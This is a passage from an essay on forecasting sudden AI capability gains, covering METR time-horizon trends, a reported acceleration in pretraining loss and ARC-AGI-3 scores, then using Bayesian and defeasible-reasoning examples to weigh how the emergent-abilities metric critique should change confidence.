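METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has followed a similar course. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that the group had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". In the original trend, task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of the doubling time for recent models of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

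On a logarithmic scale, the new line is twice as steep, so each year now brings as much progress as two years did before. Progress became faster but stayed steady, with no jump. METR already suspected a change when it published the original trend, but only six models were recent enough to show it. A change of slope is hard to recognise at first because a few good results in a row could be luck.

The same doubt came up again in spring 2026, when Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic's Mythos model had broken even the faster trend. Todd thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. By June, the record score among the models Epoch AI had evaluated was back within a point of the trend line.

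Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with steady progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, measured on company code that the models had not seen. From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

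If the faster pace lasted for ten months, loss fell by as much as it would have in almost six years at the old pace. That would be about five years ahead of the earlier trend, similar to the 2007 jump in chess. Whether this was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense depends on whether one advance or many caused it. A series of improvements would be fast growth without a break, and people at OpenAI could have watched it happen. Outsiders saw the figures only in November, most of a year after the change began.

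This finding matters to the 2021 debate because pretraining loss is closely related to perplexity, the measure at issue in the argument over GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Gwern had accepted that perplexity improved smoothly but denied that it was important. Christiano had said that deep learning was scaling up more and more predictably, with fewer and fewer big surprises, and a sevenfold change of pace counts against that. The change fits better with his prediction that AI would speed up AI research significantly before it did so radically. But he gave no date or size for that effect, and the fall in loss doesn't by itself show what caused it.

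### From under 1 percent to 79 percent

The sharpest recent change is on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

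AI Impacts' arithmetic does not work well here because the test was new and had no earlier trend. Dividing by a pace close to zero gives an enormous number of years, much as with the first scooter. A percentage score can also exaggerate a jump, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave. The result depends on how testers run the models, too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

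AI Impacts' advice about measures that start from zero is more useful. If the gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflected an equally abrupt gain in general ability, broader measures should have jumped too. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose unusually fast that autumn but ended up only months ahead of its trend. More likely, models had been improving for some time at skills the test requires, and their scores climbed steeply once those skills were good enough.

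ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuity in AI as a whole, but better evidence that an ability can go from almost absent to fairly reliable within eight months while the general trend changes much less. ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, not dangerous abilities, but the speed of the improvement is close to the short end of Steinhardt's range of six months to five years.

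## How much confidence should change

How much the metric critique should lower confidence in sudden gains depends on whether it is evidence against them (rebutting) or only weakens the evidence for them (undercutting). Probability theory can give a rough estimate of the difference.

### Removing a reason and giving a contrary one

A conclusion is defeasible if it is reasonable on the evidence so far but further information could overturn it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan would overturn this conclusion, even though every earlier swan really was white. Pollock calls the black swan a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. An ornithologist's report that some swans are not white would also count against the conclusion,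 but less strongly, because the ornithologist could be mistaken.

Then Simon, whom the person considers very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert could still be right by accident, but the person no longer has a good reason to take Herbert's word for it. Pollock calls the warning an undercutting defeater, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in a given case.

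The metric critique is mostly like Simon's warning. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that a jump in the score meant a jump in what the model had learned. They did not dispute that small models got almost no sums exactly right and large ones got many right.

After Simon's warning, the person can go back to thinking that all swans are white, because Herbert's report was the only evidence against it. Evidence can regain its force when someone defeats the objection to it. Wei tried to restore the force of the emergence graphs by pointing to jumps that remain under continuous scoring.

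Other objections to sudden gains can also be sorted into undercutting and rebutting ones. Pope argues that evolution's jump had causes specific to evolution. If he is right, the human case is no reason to expect a jump in AI or to rule one out, so his objection is undercutting. AI Impacts' finding that large discontinuities are rare is rebutting, because it is a reason to doubt that one will happen, whatever argument someone had for expecting it.

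On Pollock's account, we should still accept a conclusion supported by several arguments if at least one of them is undefeated. But this rule only covers whether to accept a conclusion, and many people instead give sudden gains some intermediate probability. Losing one of three arguments can lower that probability without settling the question.

### First illustration: evidence that loses its force

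In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives sudden gains a 30 percent chance, then hears reports of emergent abilities. The reader judges that these reports would be 1.6 times as likely if sudden gains were going to happen as if they weren't. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1.6 gives 4.8 to 7, or a chance of about 41 percent.

Now suppose the metric critique completely undercuts the reports. Researchers who used all-or-nothing scoring would then have reported jumps whether or not the idea was true, so the 1.6 becomes 1 and the reader returns to 30 percent. Someone who never gave the reports any weight should stay at 30 percent.

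A reason can also lose only part of its force. In the related field of reasons for action, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls facts that weaken a reason "attenuators", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Undercutting is the extreme case, in which the reason stops counting altogether. If the critique reduced the 1.6 to 1.2, the reader would end at about 34 percent. A partial discount is more realistic than a complete one because researchers still dispute how many jumps remain under better scoring.

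How far a reader's confidence should fall depends on how much the evidence had raised it. Another reader might have started at 5 percent and judged the reports ten times as likely if the idea were true as if it were false. That reader would have risen to about 34 percent, and should return to 5 if the reports were completely undercut. The two readers would have sounded about equally worried in early 2023, but the same paper should leave them with very different estimates.

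Stanford HAI's article moves from questioning the evidence for sudden gains to dismissing the possibility, without giving a reason for the change. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that "we don't have evidence to suggest" that large models are more than the sum of their parts. A few paragraphs later, it concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto AGI, but that conclusion would require evidence that AGI will not arrive that way.

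### Why smooth curves can count against the idea

Missing evidence for a claim is sometimes a reason to believe the opposite. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) explains when, beginning with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, but it took a good life as proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. It also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only half of each argument, and that half might have sounded reasonable.

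Yudkowsky's objection is mathematical as well as moral. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Either E turns up or it does not, so:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E turns up. The equation means that a person's current confidence is an average of the two levels it might move to, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one level is above the average, the other must be below it. So a court that would become more confident of guilt on seeing fear must become less confident on seeing calm.

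The confidence gained when a prediction comes true need not equal the confidence lost when it fails. Someone who is nearly certain that a prediction will come true should gain little confidence when it does and lose a lot when it does not.

The reader who went from 30 to 41 percent had made a commitment of this kind. Suppose the factor of 1.6 came from thinking that a careful search would find jumps 80 percent of the time if the idea were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. Then a careful search that found none should have lowered the reader's confidence from 30 percent to about 15. Learning only that the search was badly designed would leave it at 30.

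The metric critique both removes old evidence and adds new evidence. It makes the original graphs uninformative because they relied on all-or-nothing scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues also found smooth curves when they rescored the answers, which should count against any view that predicted otherwise.

### Second illustration: three reasons for the same belief

People expect sudden gains for different reasons, and not all of those reasons imply jumps on benchmarks. Suppose someone divides the same 30 percent among three routes to a sudden gain: 12 percent for AI that improves itself, 10 percent for a threshold of general intelligence, and 8 percent for jumps that come from scaling alone. These numbers are again invented, as are the table's probabilities that rescoring the benchmarks will reveal smooth curves.

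| Possibility | Before | Chance of smooth curves | After smooth curves | After real jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 12% | 0.8 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| Threshold of general intelligence | 10% | 0.6 | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| Scaling alone | 8% | 0.2 | 2.2% | 23.9% |
| No sudden gain | 70% | 0.8 | 76.5% | 52.2% |
| **Any sudden gain** | **30%** | | **23.5%** | **47.8%** |

A feedback loop in AI research could produce sudden gains without jumps between model sizes, so smooth curves are as likely if that view is right as they are if no sudden, dangerous gain is coming. Someone who thinks understanding forms once models reach some level should expect at least a few jumps to survive rescoring. If all the jumps disappear, that should surprise anyone who expects scaling alone to produce sudden gains. Smooth curves aren't certain even if no dangerous jump is coming, because models could make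 real jumps on harmless tasks.

Each new probability is the starting probability times the chance of smooth curves in that case, divided by the sum of the four products, which is 0.732. For scaling alone, 0.08 × 0.2 is 0.016, and 0.016 / 0.732 is about 2.2 percent. The total probability of sudden gains falls from 30 to about 23.5 percent, mostly because the probability of scaling alone falls from 8 to about 2.2 percent.

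The last column shows what would have happened if the jumps had survived. The person started with a 73 percent chance of losing 6.5 points and a 27 percent chance of gaining almost 18. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain cancel out, as Yudkowsky's rule requires.

Some people who believe in a threshold would reject the 0.6 chance of smooth curves. They might say that current benchmarks don't measure the kind of generality they have in mind, so their view implies nothing about the curves. The chance of smooth curves under their view should then be 0.8, the same as if no sudden gain were coming. With that change, the threshold view ends with a probability of 10.6 percent instead of 8.2, and the total falls only to about 25.5 percent.

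If the jumps had held up, the version that makes no prediction about them would have ended at about 8 percent instead of 15. Its probability would have fallen slightly because the evidence would have favoured scaling over every other possibility in the table.

How the initial 30 percent is divided between scaling alone and self-improvement matters much more. Someone who attributes all of it to scaling alone should drop to about 10 percent after learning that the curves are smooth, while someone who attributes all of it to self-improvement should stay at 30 percent. Two people who start with the same probability of sudden gains can therefore both be right to give the metric critique different weight.

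These calculations assume that the curves are definitely smooth, which is too simple. If the person in the table sees a 90 percent chance that the curves are smooth and a 10 percent chance that the jumps are real, the total should be about 26 percent. If the chance that the curves are smooth is 80 percent, the total should be about 28 percent, which is hardly below the starting point.

### A reader whom the graphs persuaded

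The LessWrong user aog took the study by Wei and colleagues as evidence of surprising jumps, but did not think it settled the debate about a hard takeoff. So the metric critique should have reversed most of aog's conclusions about jumps, but much less of aog's view of a hard takeoff.

Some of the change in confidence should probably have remained in any case. Under the post, aog listed Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, the research on grokking, and the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano as related material, only some of which depends on all-or-nothing scores. Models had also surprised people in ways that didn't depend on the choice of metric, as when PaLM succeeded on a test that experts had thought would need a different design.

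Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), suggests a way to check whether a reader's first reaction was too strong. Nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their confidence in something will later double, because the average of their possible future levels would then be higher than their present one. For the same reason, nobody should put the chance of a tenfold rise above 10 percent.

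The reader in the first illustration who went from 5 to 34 percent became almost seven times as confident. Before seeing the graphs, that reader should have thought the chance of such a large increase was at most about one in seven. If the reader already expected large models to show new abilities, the graphs added little new information and should have raised their confidence less.

Carlsmith thinks people often react strongly to things they already expected, because seeing something makes it feel real. In April 2023 he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a small simulated town held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation. He counts this shift as a mistake, because a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he had not doubted it. A sharply rising graph could affect people in the same way, by illustrating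 an argument they had known only in the abstract.

Carlsmith's rule allows for large changes in confidence. Someone who had never thought about how language models improve could have changed their view a great deal after reading the emergence study, and then had to reverse most of that change a year later.

### Proponents and their predictions

The critique mattered more for Steinhardt than for most, because he had offered to bet that more phase transitions would follow. If careful scoring removed the jumps, he would lose evidence he had used, and his prediction would be wrong.

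Soares is the closest real example of a proponent who ruled out evidence in advance, though he was discussing how well models answer moral questions, not the shape of benchmark curves. Ruling out evidence in advance is a legitimate way to avoid the witch court's mistake, but if good answers to moral questions are not evidence that alignment is easy, then bad answers are not evidence that it is hard.

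Someone who said in 2022 that benchmark curves were irrelevant to the sharp left turn could have ignored the metric critique a year later. But they could not now cite the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores as support, unless they first explained what made that test different and what slow progress on it would have meant.

It would be less honest to cite the emergence graphs as support in 2022 and then call the critique irrelevant in 2023. There seems to be no clear case of a prominent proponent who did both. In the second illustration, someone who did both would give jumps a chance of 0.4 on the threshold view when the news was good, and smooth curves a chance of 0.8 on the same view when the news was bad. Those chances add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the two outcomes must happen.

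People can honestly change their minds about what their view predicts. Someone might read the critique and realise that a threshold of general intelligence never implied jumps in arithmetic scores. But then the emergence graphs never supported their view either, and they should give up the confidence they gained from the graphs.

Yudkowsky's use of evidence from Go is harder to judge. In 2017 he cited fast progress at Go, but in 2021 he dismissed the smooth trend in language models' perplexity, so a critic could accuse him of counting evidence only when it supported his view.

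Yudkowsky could reasonably and consistently give more weight to an AI beating the best human player than to a lower perplexity, because the first is closer to the abilities he worries about. Christiano's own estimate that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of trend also supports him. But by the rule Yudkowsky explained in 2007, he would have had to become less confident if progress at Go had been slow.

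Carlsmith generally considers becoming steadily more worried a warning sign of cheating, because people should expect to move towards the truth, whatever it is. But he describes an exception for dangers that depend on a likely but uncertain event. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by a certain date and would then bring a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, making the total risk 4 percent. If AI keeps improving until AGI by that date is certain, the risk rises to 5 percent, even if the improvement was perfectly smooth. This person can expect to become more worried before becoming less so, but only by a limited amount.

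### Independence is not strength

In the second illustration, self-improvement rose from 12 to 13 percent only because scaling alone lost most of its share. The view that no sudden gain is coming gained more than six points. The odds between self-improvement and no sudden gain stayed at about 1 to 6, because smooth curves were equally likely under both. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the critique strengthened the self-improvement argument.

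A problem with benchmark results neither strengthens nor weakens an argument that doesn't depend on them. If someone had good reasons to give self-improvement a 12 percent probability, those reasons still hold, but if their reasons only ever justified 2 percent, the benchmark problem adds no support for the higher figure.

An argument can also be independent of the evidence because it makes few predictions. No test of a language model could have weakened Good's paragraph from 1965, because it was only a deduction from a definition. Eth and Davidson's argument does not need benchmark jumps either, but measurements that put r, the returns to research, well below 1 would count against it. This is a strength, because if new experiments kept producing high values of r, people would have a reason to believe the argument that Good's definition alone could never give them.

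The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on benchmarks either, and critics have attacked it on other grounds for years. If correct, Pope's objection damages it as much as the metric critique damages the argument from scaling. So a proponent who answers the metric critique by pointing to human evolution is switching to another disputed argument, and still has to defend it.

### A weak argument for an old conclusion

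The opposite mistake is to conclude that the idea of sudden gains is false because a weak popular argument for it failed. People can give bad arguments for true conclusions. But it would be just as wrong to say that a bad argument never counts against anything.

Guive's *Updating on Bad Arguments* explains why with an example in which someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. Richard, a sensible friend, thinks the chance is higher and offers to explain why. A good explanation would raise the 10 percent, so by the rule about expected evidence, a bad explanation must lower it, at least a little.

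How much confidence should fall depends on how likely Richard was to know a good argument if there was one. Guive notes that a failure by the world's leading expert on these animals would be more revealing than one by an amateur. In another invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the idea of sudden gains is true. The reader expects a magazine article to make a good case for the idea 30 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A bad article should lower the reader's confidence to about 27 percent. For a book by a leading proponent, the reader might expect a good case 80 percent of the time if the idea is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. A bad book should then lower the reader's confidence from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

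Most people learned of the emergence graphs through articles, an open letter and discussions of a paper mainly about how to score language models. Readers should not expect to find the best case for an intelligence explosion in such sources, so the failure of the version presented there is only slight evidence against the older idea.

People may also leave out the evidence that convinced them. *Bad arguments as evidence* describes an imaginary world where many people have seen God but know they would only be criticized for saying so, so they offer standard arguments about the origin of the universe instead. Listeners find these arguments bad and wonder why anyone believes them. Some of the people who signed the 2023 letter about "emergent capabilities" may similarly have been thinking of Bostrom's book, or of something they had seen at work, and accepted the phrase because it was easy to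 understand. This is another reason not to treat the phrase as their whole case.

Guive's rule also applies to weak arguments against worrying. If a reader expected critics to have a good reason to think AGI will come with plenty of warning, and the critics offered only a result about arithmetic and multiple-choice scores, the reader should become slightly less confident that a good reason exists.

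None of this should matter much to someone who has studied the original arguments, because a popular version is useful evidence mainly to people who do not know the better versions. Someone who has examined Eth and Davidson's estimates of r and found them unconvincing should lower their confidence for that reason, whatever they think of the emergence graphs.
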